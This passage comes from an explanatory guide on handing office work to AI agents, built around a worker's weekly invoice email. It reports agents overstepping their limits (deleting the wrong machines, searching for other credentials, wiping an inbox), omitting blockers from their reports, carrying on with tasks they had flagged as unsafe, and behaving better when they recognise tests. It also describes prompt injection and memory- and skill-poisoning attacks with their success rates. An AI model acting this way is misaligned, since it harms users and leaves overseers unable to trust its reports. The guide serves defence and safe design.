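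A product can also make a step easier to undo. For example, the agent could tell Dana that the email will go out in 30 minutes and let her cancel it. This would work well if she were at her desk, but if she were in a meeting, the email would go out before she saw it. A delayed email is therefore closer to "act and report" than to "act after confirmation", and Dana should know that when she chooses it.

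### Limits on recipients, amounts, accounts and duration

A level of authority is too broad without limits. "Send after confirmation" could apply to any email to anyone. Dana's permission for the next 12 Mondays might look like this:

```
Client: Norwood only
May read: Norwood's invoices and Dana's work email
May change: the weekly spreadsheet
May send: one email a week, to Marta's usual address,
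  after Dana confirms
Stop and ask if: the total is above £8,000
Ends: 26 February 2027
```

The limit on recipients prevents the worst mistake, sending the client's figures to a stranger. It should specify an exact address, because "the finance contact" leaves the agent to decide who that is. The limit of one email a week would keep a stuck agent from sending the same message repeatedly.

This job doesn't spend money, but a limit on the invoice total can still help flag mistakes. If Norwood's invoices usually total £3,000 to £6,000, a total above £8,000 may mean that the export included another client. A limit of £6,100 would interrupt Dana too often, and one of £50,000 would catch almost nothing. An agent that makes payments needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment, since 20 payments of £500 add up to £10,000.

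Limits on the agent's account are often the most reliable, because the system it logs in to enforces them. If Dana's company gives the agent a login that can read invoices but not change anything, the agent can't tick the approval box, whatever its skill file contains.

Permissions also need an end date, because people forget they gave them. By spring, Dana may have handed Norwood over to a colleague. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, every scope had to include an end time, after which the assistant would stop until the user confirmed a new one. Renewing every 12 weeks would take Dana a minute and give her a reason to reread the limits.

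The software that runs the agent should enforce these limits. OpenAI recommended recording the scope for this purpose, with separate fields for the tools the agent may use, the latest time and the maximum cost. The same limits should apply to any other agent the agent gives part of the work to.

### Overreach in practice

Overreach is hard to detect because the action helps with the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "overeager" behaviour and gives examples based on internal incidents with Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have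 belonged to someone else. In a third case, a login failed and the agent started searching for other credentials.

Each of these could happen in an office. If Marta's address stopped working, Dana's agent might pick the most similar name in her contacts. If the accounting site refused the agent's login, the agent might try a password it found in her email.

Anthropic built auto mode partly to stop agents from doing more than the user authorised. A second model checks any action that could do real damage and blocks it if the user hasn't authorised it. This checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real overeager actions, it missed nine (17%). With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of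 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes the user had made a general request that didn't cover the action, and sometimes they had approved something similar earlier. A checker could make the same mistake with Dana by treating her approval of last week's email to Marta as approval of this week's email to the stand-in.

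These figures measure how well the checker works. They don't measure how often Claude overreaches, because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses real sessions from May and June 2026 to compare auto mode with approving actions by hand. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

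The figures come only from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so the rates across all sessions are probably much lower. People who chose auto mode may also have used it for different work, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the checker.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker with dangerous actions written to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had seen some of the test cases while making the changes. Among the cases Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

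All of these tests concern programming, and the figures come from a company that sells the product. Results for office work could be better or worse. Programmers can often restore what an agent deletes because they keep old versions of their files, but an office worker can't take back an email that a client has read.

### How people answer permission requests

The usual protection against overreach is to ask the user before each action, but people nearly always say yes. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

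A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, someone has to show them some.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a practice environment. At some point in each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, but would have allowed six that testers refused.

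The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of the drop may be because the testers who got through that many requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

People are probably more careful with their own files than these testers were with practice ones. Dana would also see only one request a week, about a client she knows. But for the automation to save her any time, she has to catch more than 70% of the agent's mistakes, about five times the testers' rate.

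The study covers single sessions, so it can't show how approval changes over months of use. Judging by their settings, many people seem to get tired of answering. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

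If a programmer gets 50 approval requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one appears about once a month. By then the programmer has approved about 1,000 harmless ones, and each approval has made the next a little more automatic.

### Fewer, better-placed checks

Frequent confirmation lets a new user learn what the agent does and use knowledge that no automatic checker has, such as what a client said on the phone. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the checker may allow a risky action if the user's intent is unclear or the checker lacks context.

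But every extra request makes the important one easier to miss. If Dana had to confirm each of the first six steps in the table, she would answer 312 requests a year, most of them about things like exporting a file. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also warned that a scope requiring several confirmations for trivial actions can teach people to confirm everything.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Some of this gap must exist because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

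Anthropic has mostly replaced requests for permission with its checker. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so it now matters to office workers as well as programmers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

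The best arrangement for Dana is probably an automatic check on every step and one confirmation just before the email goes out. The agent has finished the rest of the work by then, so she can judge the whole result. The confirmation request should show the recipient, dates and total, along with anything that differs from last week. She would learn more from "Same recipient as last week, one invoice fewer" than from the full email.

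The assistant could also test whether Dana reads the requests she approves. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into the pictures they check. Every couple of months, the assistant could show Dana a request with the wrong recipient and block the email if she approved it. She would have to agree to this in advance, and some people would find it insulting, but it would show whether her confirmation still protects the client.

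It would also help Dana decide when to give the agent more authority. After 12 approvals in a row, it would be natural to let the agent send the email and report afterwards. But her approvals are good evidence about the agent only if she would have noticed a mistake. If she caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, an agent that got the email wrong every week would still have about a 17% chance of collecting 12 approvals.

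When she does raise the level, she can limit the change to ordinary weeks. The agent could send the email without asking if the recipient is Marta, the total is within the usual range, and it has found no dispute or out-of-office notice. In any other week, it would still have to ask.

The agent also needs an instruction for when it asks and nobody answers. In Claude Code, when the checker blocks an agent, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user, and if there is no user to ask, the program stops. Dana's agent should save the draft, tell her it is waiting, and leave the email unsent, because Marta can manage with totals that arrive on Monday afternoon.

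## Running the automation and catching its mistakes

Suppose Dana's agent has done well for several months, and in ordinary weeks she now lets it send the invoice email without asking. The email goes out at nine on Monday, often while she is in a meeting. She no longer checks it before the client sees it, so she finds out about a mistake only if the agent reports it or somebody complains.

### What can go wrong on a Monday

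An automation can start when it shouldn't. The first Monday in May is a public holiday in Britain, where Dana works. All 12 recorded Mondays were working days, so the skill has no rule for holidays and runs anyway. Dana's colleagues normally enter the last of the previous week's invoices early on Monday, so on the holiday the export is incomplete. Marta receives a total that is too low, and Dana discovers this on Tuesday at the earliest.

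An automation triggered by an event can also run too often. Dana might set hers to start when the accounting site emails her that the week's invoices are ready. If the site sent that email again after a correction, the job would run twice, and her limit of one email a week would block the second message, which has the right figures.

The software or the recipient can change too. If the accounting site starts hiding paid invoices by default, the "Export" button still works, but the file is missing three invoices. The skill compares the spreadsheet total with the export total, and they match because both come from the same incomplete file, so Dana sees a normal report. Marta may notice the gap when she checks her own records at the end of the month.

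If Marta leaves Norwood and the email to her old address bounces, Dana will get the bounce notice within minutes. If Norwood instead forwards Marta's mail to a shared mailbox, the totals will go every week to whoever reads that mailbox, and Dana won't be notified.

When an input is missing, the agent may guess. Suppose the site logs the agent out before the export, and last week's file is still in the downloads folder. If the agent uses that file, it sends Marta last week's figures with this week's date. She will probably notice that the total is identical to last week's and write back the same day. A more plausible guess is harder to spot. If the agent can't read one scanned invoice and enters £400 because the last three were for £400, nobody has a reason to check it.

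The agent may also leave a failure out of its report. Dana's skill includes a search of her email for disputes. If the search fails and the agent carries on, it might report only "Totals sent to Marta". That is true, but Dana will assume the agent checked for disputes until the client complains.

Finally, a safeguard can disappear during a long run. When a run fills the model's context window, many agent programs replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called context compaction. If the summary leaves out "stop if the total is above £8,000", the agent continues without that rule, and Dana sees no warning. Her 12-minute job is probably too short for this to happen, but it might happen in a year-end version that reads several hundred invoices and emails.

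### How small errors add up

Each of these problems may be rare, but a job has many steps. Suppose Dana's has ten, each step works 99% of the time, and a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that all ten work is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

The agent would therefore fail on almost 10% of Mondays, or about five a year. The table gives the expected number of failed Mondays a year for other cases.

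| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 33.4 |

To fail only once a year, a ten-step job needs steps that work about 99.8% of the time.

Real steps aren't independent. If the accounting site is down, the login, the search and the export all fail on the same morning, so the failures fall on fewer Mondays. If each step fails 1% of the time, the agent fails on about one Monday every two years when all ten steps always fail together, and on 5.2 Mondays a year when no two steps ever fail on the same Monday. At that failure rate, assuming independence gives nearly the most pessimistic answer.

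The 1% figure may be wrong, however, because a developer who tests each step separately gives it correct input, while in a real run each step gets whatever the earlier ones produced. An agent that almost always finds the right address for a client may do much worse when an earlier step has opened the wrong client's record.

Failures also cluster in time. After Marta leaves, every Monday's email is wrong until someone notices, so "five a year" could mean five wrong emails in a row. Failures may also cluster in unusual weeks. About one Monday in six is unusual, and if all the failures fell on those Mondays, the agent would get 57% of them wrong and make no mistakes in ordinary weeks.

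How much the failures matter depends on whether the agent catches them. The automation saves Dana 12 minutes a week if nobody reviews its work. If each of the five failures ends in a wrong email that takes three hours to fix, she is about five hours worse off after a year, counting the 40 minutes of set-up. If the agent catches four of the five and stops, she does the job by hand on those Mondays and still saves about six hours over the year.

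### Agents that carry on regardless

An agent has to recognise that a job no longer makes sense before it can stop, and the models of 2025 were bad at this. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them as computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks that a sensible assistant would have questioned at some point.

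In 30 of the tasks, the request looked harmless until the agent opened the files. One user asked the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the document also contained private notes. Another 30 tasks left out something the agent needed, such as an email address or the amount of a transfer. The last 30 were contradictory or impossible, such as a request for 20,000 gigabytes of swap space on a 54-gigabyte disk. After failing in the settings window, some agents switched to more powerful commands, which sometimes left the practice machine unable to start.

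Another model judged whether the agent intended the unwanted action and whether it completed it. On average, the agents intended the action in 81% of tasks and completed it in 41%. In the tasks with missing details, which are closest to Dana's unreadable invoice, the figures were 74% and 43%. Claude Opus 4 intended the action least often, in 63% of tasks. Two small models completed only about a fifth of the unwanted actions, but they intended them as often as most of the other models did, so they were less capable rather than more careful.

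These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour and refined them in trial runs until they reliably did. The judge agreed with people on about 94% of the labels compared, but all of those labels came from runs by a single model.

The study also found that written warnings reduced agents' bad intentions but didn't eliminate them. When the researchers told agents to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, and to reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate of bad intentions fell from 63% to 21%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84% to 44%. Dana's instruction to stop if a week doesn't fit the steps is therefore worth including, but she shouldn't depend on it.

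Some agents flagged the problem and went ahead anyway, so a sensible warning in an agent's notes doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. In one run, o4-mini wrote that a file setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied the insecure one. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 described the 20,000-gigabyte request as unsafe and unrealistic, then proceeded because the user had asked for it.

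*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for more serious cases, in which a computer-use agent causes harm even though the request was harmless and nobody tried to trick it. The researchers vary the wording of the request without making the user appear to want the harm. They don't count ordinary mistakes. When an agent's reasoning is available, they count a case only if the reasoning shows a coordinated effort toward the harmful result.

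By that definition, an agent that mistyped Marta's address would have made a mistake. An agent that couldn't open the spreadsheet, reasoned about how to get in, and removed the password protection for everyone might count as unintended behaviour. A simple comparison with an approved list catches the typing error, but an agent looking for a way around an obstacle may also find a way around a check. Either failure could do Dana the same amount of harm, so a study that leaves out ordinary mistakes covers only part of her risk.

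OpenAI reported a case of this kind in its system card for GPT-5.6, which sets out the model's safety tests. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal use, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. The equivalent in Dana's office would be an agent that couldn't find Norwood's invoices and sent another client's.

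### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does better on the company's own tests. One test measured how often models caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. According to OpenAI, Astra caused them 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 75% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Extra confirmation and automated review made these outcomes rarer still.

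The improvement was smaller in a test closer to everyday use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Dana can't tell from relative figures how often to expect trouble. An 89% drop could mean that bad outcomes fell from ten runs in 100 to about one, or from ten in 10,000 to about one. She would also need to know how closely the tests resemble a weekly invoice email.

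In November, OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex reduce these omissions substantially.

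For an unattended job, the second result could cancel much of the benefit of the first. If the new model does something wrong less often but leaves out more of what it couldn't do, Dana gets fewer bad emails but is less likely to find the ones that remain. Which effect is larger depends on rates that nobody has measured for work like hers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception". An omission can mislead Dana whether or not the model meant to deceive her, and her remedy is the same either way. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a stronger claim from The New Stack, that the model is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline omits the comparison. Owen's advice to check an agent's claim that it has finished is still sound.

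The good result may also be less reliable than it looks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. An agent that recognises a simulated office may behave better there than in a real one. Mowshowitz therefore expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and interprets similar scores on most of them as a decline.

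### The deleted emails

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a Mac mini, had started deleting the emails in her inbox. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her instruction: "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete". She had also told it not to act until she said so.

The setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her real, much larger one. When the agent began deleting emails, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped it by killing all the processes on the machine. According to Goldman (2026) in Fortune, she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

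The accounts disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200, while Goldman says the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's AI-written summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The person it happened to described the incident publicly the same day, but the coverage relies on her posts, so repeated reports don't make the count more certain.

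The explanation also comes from Yue, who said that the large inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction to wait. This is plausible and would explain why weeks of testing had gone well, since a small inbox might never fill the context window. But she had asked only for suggestions, so an agent that had lost only that instruction should still have produced a list. The compacted summary may have changed the task as well. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she didn't yet know whether she had missed one.

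Whatever the exact cause, Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the text that the program was compressing. The program could copy such sentences back in, word for word, after each compaction, though the model could still fail to follow them. A login that can read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox even if the agent had lost all her instructions. If the job required deleting, the mail system could have limited the agent to 20 deletions an hour, which would have given Yue time to reach her desk.

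A message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent reads it and follows it. Dana also needs a way to revoke the agent's access to her email from another device, such as her phone. The mail system will then reject the agent's requests whatever the agent does. She should test this once before she needs it.

### Checking before it acts

The easiest protection to add is a precondition check, a test that must pass before the job continues. The short program that already checks Dana's total, dates and recipient can also confirm that today is a working day, that the export file is from this morning and contains only Norwood's invoices, and that no email has gone out this week. These checks catch the holiday, the old file in the downloads folder and the duplicate run, and they don't depend on the model following an instruction.

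A check is much stronger if it uses a second source. Comparing the spreadsheet with the export can't reveal invoices that are missing from both. If Dana's company numbers each client's invoices in sequence, a jump from 214 to 216 shows that one is missing, even if the website didn't display it. The code could also compare the export with the emails in which the company sent the invoices to Norwood.

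Coded checks catch only the problems somebody anticipated. For anything else, such as a new notice on the website or an unfamiliar kind of invoice, the agent has to notice the surprise and stop. This safeguard is useful, but the results on blind persistence suggest that agents don't reliably stop. Telling the agent exactly what counts as a missing input may help. For example, "If you can't read an amount, leave it blank and stop" gives it less room to guess than "use good judgement".

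False alarms also add up. If Dana's job has ten checks and each raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the job will stop for no reason on about five Mondays a year. That is acceptable for a 12-minute job, since each needless stop takes at most a few minutes longer than doing the job by hand. For an agent that handles 50 jobs a day, the same checks would produce nearly five false alarms every day, and people would soon start dismissing them.

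If the agent stops halfway through the weekly spreadsheet, Dana may open a file that looks finished but isn't. The agent should work on a copy, replace the original only when every check has passed, and leave the email until last.

### A log that shows the gaps

Dana needs a record that she can read in a few seconds. A paragraph written by the agent is a poor choice, because a fluent account of what went well can leave out the rest. A fixed form is better. The software fills in a line for every required step, using results from the accounting site and the mail system where it can:

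```
Monday 12 April, 9:06
Export          14 invoices, 5 to 11 April
Total           £5,120 (last week £4,870)
Dispute search  FAILED: mail search did not respond
Recipient       Marta, usual address
Email           NOT SENT: waiting for Dana
```

If the agent had skipped the dispute search, that line of the form would read "not run", so Dana could see the omission. The agent can still add a note in its own words, and Dana can open the full list of actions if something looks wrong.

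The form can't reveal a step that nobody included, and it can be wrong if the agent fills in the results itself. For example, "no disputes found" may mean that the agent searched the wrong folder. "Searched 312 emails, no disputes found" is more informative, because Dana would notice if the agent had searched only three.

A log also depends on the agent running. If the program crashes at nine, it can't report the crash, and Dana can't tell from her empty inbox whether it failed or had nothing to do. A separate program should check for a message at half past nine and alert her if none has arrived.

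Dana will probably stop opening even a good log after 30 normal Mondays. Sending her a message only when a line differs from usual would help, as long as the separate program keeps checking that the job ran. Someone still has to look at ordinary weeks from time to time, because the most dangerous errors look ordinary. Dana could compare one email a month with the accounting site, which would take about three minutes and would probably have exposed the hidden invoices within a few weeks.

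### Undo and delayed sending

Undo works well for files. The agent can save a copy of the spreadsheet before each run, and move files to a bin instead of deleting them. The copies have to last longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake. If Marta finds an error at the end of the month, a copy that the software erased after seven days won't help her.

Restoring an old copy can also erase later work. Suppose the agent fills in the wrong figures on Monday, Dana adds notes to the same spreadsheet on Tuesday, and she discovers the error on Wednesday. Restoring the version from before the run would delete her notes. A log of each cell the agent changed, with its old and new values, would let her undo only those changes.

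Once Marta has read an email, Dana can't take it back. She can send a correction, but Marta may already have passed on the total, and if the email went to a stranger, the stranger has already seen the client's figures. A 30-minute delay before sending doesn't help if Dana is in a meeting, so the software could instead hold the email until she next unlocks her computer.

A delay also creates a small new risk. If the agent searches for disputes at 9:05 and the email goes out at 9:35, the search will miss a complaint that arrives at 9:20. The software should repeat the checks just before it sends the email.

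### Expiry and renewed consent

Some faults get past all of this, but an end date on the agent's permission limits how long they can last. Suppose Marta leaves, Norwood forwards her mail, and Dana finds out only when she has to renew the permission. If permissions last 12 weeks and Marta is equally likely to leave before any of the 12 Mondays, an average of 6.5 emails go to the wrong reader. With four-week permissions, the average is 2.5, but Dana has to renew 13 times a year instead of about four.

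That calculation assumes she notices the problem when she renews. A button labelled "Renew" is easy to click without thinking, like any other permission request. The assistant could instead ask her to choose the current contact from a short list, with no name selected in advance. She would have to think about who it is, and might remember that she hasn't heard from Marta since March. The same screen could show how many runs finished, how many stopped, and what she corrected.

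Permission should also lapse before its end date if circumstances change. A new version of the model, an edited skill or a redesigned accounting site makes the agent's past record weaker evidence of how it will perform next Monday. After any of these changes, the agent could go back to asking Dana before it sends, then stop asking after a few weeks of correct drafts. Companies update models often, so applying this rule strictly might leave her confirming nearly every email. After a minor update, a reasonable compromise is to replay the saved test weeks and return to confirmation only if the results differ.

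An expired permission can also cause a failure. If it runs out while Dana is on holiday, Norwood gets no totals and nobody at her company knows why. The assistant should warn her a week or two ahead and let her name a colleague who can take over. If nobody renews the permission in time, the agent can still prepare the spreadsheet and a draft, and tell the colleague that both are waiting.

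## Keeping planted instructions and private information out

The mistakes described so far were accidental, but someone could also cause one deliberately by planting instructions in text that Dana's assistant will read. Even if nobody interferes, the assistant can include private information about one client in an email to another. Both risks grow as an assistant reads and remembers more.

### From a web page to the invoice email

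Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text and can't reliably tell Dana's instructions from a stranger's. In an ordinary chat, Dana limits the risk by choosing what to paste or attach. With Computer History on, ChatGPT also receives text from the websites, emails and shared documents she opens, including pages she barely looks at, unless she has excluded them.

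OpenAI warned in its documentation for Chronicle that the feature increased the risk of prompt injection from whatever was on the screen. Replacing screenshots with events didn't remove this risk. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives a similar warning for the new feature, covering both apps and websites. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* quotes the warning that if a site contains malicious instructions, "ChatGPT or Codex might follow those instructions".

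Suppose Dana reads an article about invoicing, and a stranger has commented under it that it's normal to send copies of invoices to an outside address. The assistant's summary of those ten minutes mentions the practice as relevant to her work. Weeks later, when the assistant writes her invoice skill, it finds that note and adds a step to send the copies. Dana reads the skill quickly and approves it. Every Monday after that, the agent sends Norwood's totals to the stranger as well as to Marta.

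The sentence looks more trustworthy at each stage. It starts as a stranger's comment, becomes the assistant's note, and ends as an instruction that Dana has approved. By then the app has deleted the events, and the comment may be gone too, so she would struggle to find out where the step came from.

If an assistant follows a planted instruction in a single reply, the harm often ends there, but an instruction saved in a weekly skill can do harm 52 times a year after one successful attack. The delay also makes the cause harder to find, because nothing unusual happens on the day Dana reads the comment. If she later deletes the memory, the step remains in the skill.

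In the studies below, researchers tested parts of this path in systems other than Computer History, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it would happen to Dana.

### Planted memories

The basic problem appeared soon after assistants gained memory. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* examined how connected apps, uploaded documents and web pages could plant false memories in ChatGPT. In 2025, another group reported that it had planted records in agents' memories in over 95% of attempts and, on most of its datasets, changed their later behaviour with a success rate of over 70%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that those tests mostly used idealised settings.

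*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage separately on six models. The models received documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, with planted text designed to create a false memory about the user. The table gives the results for the 200 of 700 cases in which the false memory concerned actions an agent might take. Its last two columns cover later requests on a related subject.

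| Model | Stored the false memory | Memory system retrieved it later | Model acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude did much better than the others at the first stage, but still acted on most of the false memories that researchers placed in its store. It was also more likely to store false preferences and opinions, and stored 64% of them. When all three stages were combined and a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, the attacks led to the intended action in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

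The memory system retrieved the false memory for only 13% to 18% of unrelated requests. A false memory about invoices would therefore probably do nothing until Dana's agent worked on invoices, when it could do the most damage.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 out of 25 worked on each. They had picked attacks that already worked in the main tests, so this confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how common it is. Newer models may resist these attacks better.

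An assistant can do ordinary work well and still be vulnerable to planted memories. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly when their memory had not been tampered with, but planted memories moved 55% to 67% of their responses toward what the attacker wanted. Content from tools or other agents did more damage than content the user typed, which is a concern for assistants that learn mostly from what is on the screen.

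Memory design also matters. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that planted text affected later tasks in all five memory systems it tested, some more than others. One system, Mem0, stored the planted text 61% of the time. Mem0 extracts separate facts from a session instead of keeping everything, which may have removed some of the attacks by accident.

### False successes and poisoned skills

An assistant that learns from experience may also trust a false record of a past success. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes a 2025 attack called MemoryGraft, which used outside content to plant such records through an agent's normal way of saving memories.

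Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, by planting false accounts of successful tasks in the material the agents read. OpenClaw stored the false accounts in 32% of cases and Hermes in 73%. Once stored, the accounts influenced a later session 12% of the time in OpenClaw and 35% in Hermes, or about 4% and 26% of all attempts.

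Hermes also writes skills from tasks it has completed and saves them without any check on their contents. A planted step got into a skill in 58% of attempts, and Hermes followed 62% of those steps in a later session, so about 36% of attempts succeeded. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to how they use memory. OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to, while Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session. Hermes's behaviors help an agent with long jobs but also make it easier to poison.

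Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Some tests labelled the planted text as untrusted, which may have made the attacks harder than they would be in practice.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, studied systems that combine many records into one skill. When three of 30 records came from an attacker, a harmful instruction appeared in the finished skill in 91% of trials with one system, SkillClaw, and 61.5% with another, Trace2Skill. In one set of tests, with 25 trials for each number of planted records, the attack succeeded in five trials with one planted record, 21 with two, and all 25 with three. The researchers checked only the text of the skills, so they don't know how often an agent would have obeyed the harmful instruction.

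Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repeated this attack in *SkillPoison* and got a very different result. Trace2Skill rejected it all nine times. Only three of 36 attempts with this attack and a similar one fully succeeded. The two groups may have used different models and harmful instructions, and nine attempts is a small number, but the gap is too large to treat 91% or 61.5% as a general success rate.

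Zhang and colleagues then reached 95.7% with a method that used only genuine, correct records. In each record, the unwanted action was right for that task, but the system turned it into a general rule. The attacker had to choose which records the system learned from and add notes to them, which is far more control than a stranger with a web page would have. An assistant can also make this mistake without an attacker. For example, it might learn from one unusual Monday that the totals always go to Marta's stand-in.

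Neither study tested an assistant that learns from one person's computer. A stranger can't add extra Mondays to Dana's record, but could get the same sentence into several of them, for instance through a weekly newsletter. An assistant should therefore count how often Dana did something, not how often it appeared on her screen.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies are already trying to plant memories in assistants, mostly to sell things. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. The links, often behind a "Summarize with AI" button, open an assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Anyone can add such a button to a website with free tools.

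All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and found that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Dana is probably more likely to face this kind of manipulation than theft. An assistant might suggest a paid invoicing service for her skill because of a button she clicked in the spring. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that commercial messages were among the easiest false memories to plant, while instructions to send data elsewhere were among the harder ones.

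Malicious skills exist too, but they seem to be rare. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630. A single group or person had made more than half of them, and the registries removed all 157. The true number may be higher, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an initial scan had flagged, for up to 60 seconds at a time.

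A larger number of skills depend on text that somebody else can change. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of 142,836 published skills found that about one in eight refers to outside instructions that the agent has no reason to trust. Such a skill could be harmless when Dana installs it and become harmful when someone edits the page it refers to. A skill written from her own record avoids this risk unless the assistant adds such a reference.

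### Contextual integrity

Private information can also reach the wrong person without an attacker. Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that information carries the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that, under this theory, whether a particular flow of information is appropriate depends on the people's roles, the purpose and the norms between them, rather than on whether the information is public or private.

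Dana also prepares invoices for a second invented client, Eastgate, whose finance manager has told her in confidence that the company is short of cash. Dana has agreed to let Eastgate pay two weeks late. One Monday, Marta asks whether Norwood could also pay two weeks late. The agent adds a friendly line to the weekly email saying this should be fine, because Eastgate is short of cash and just got the same extension.

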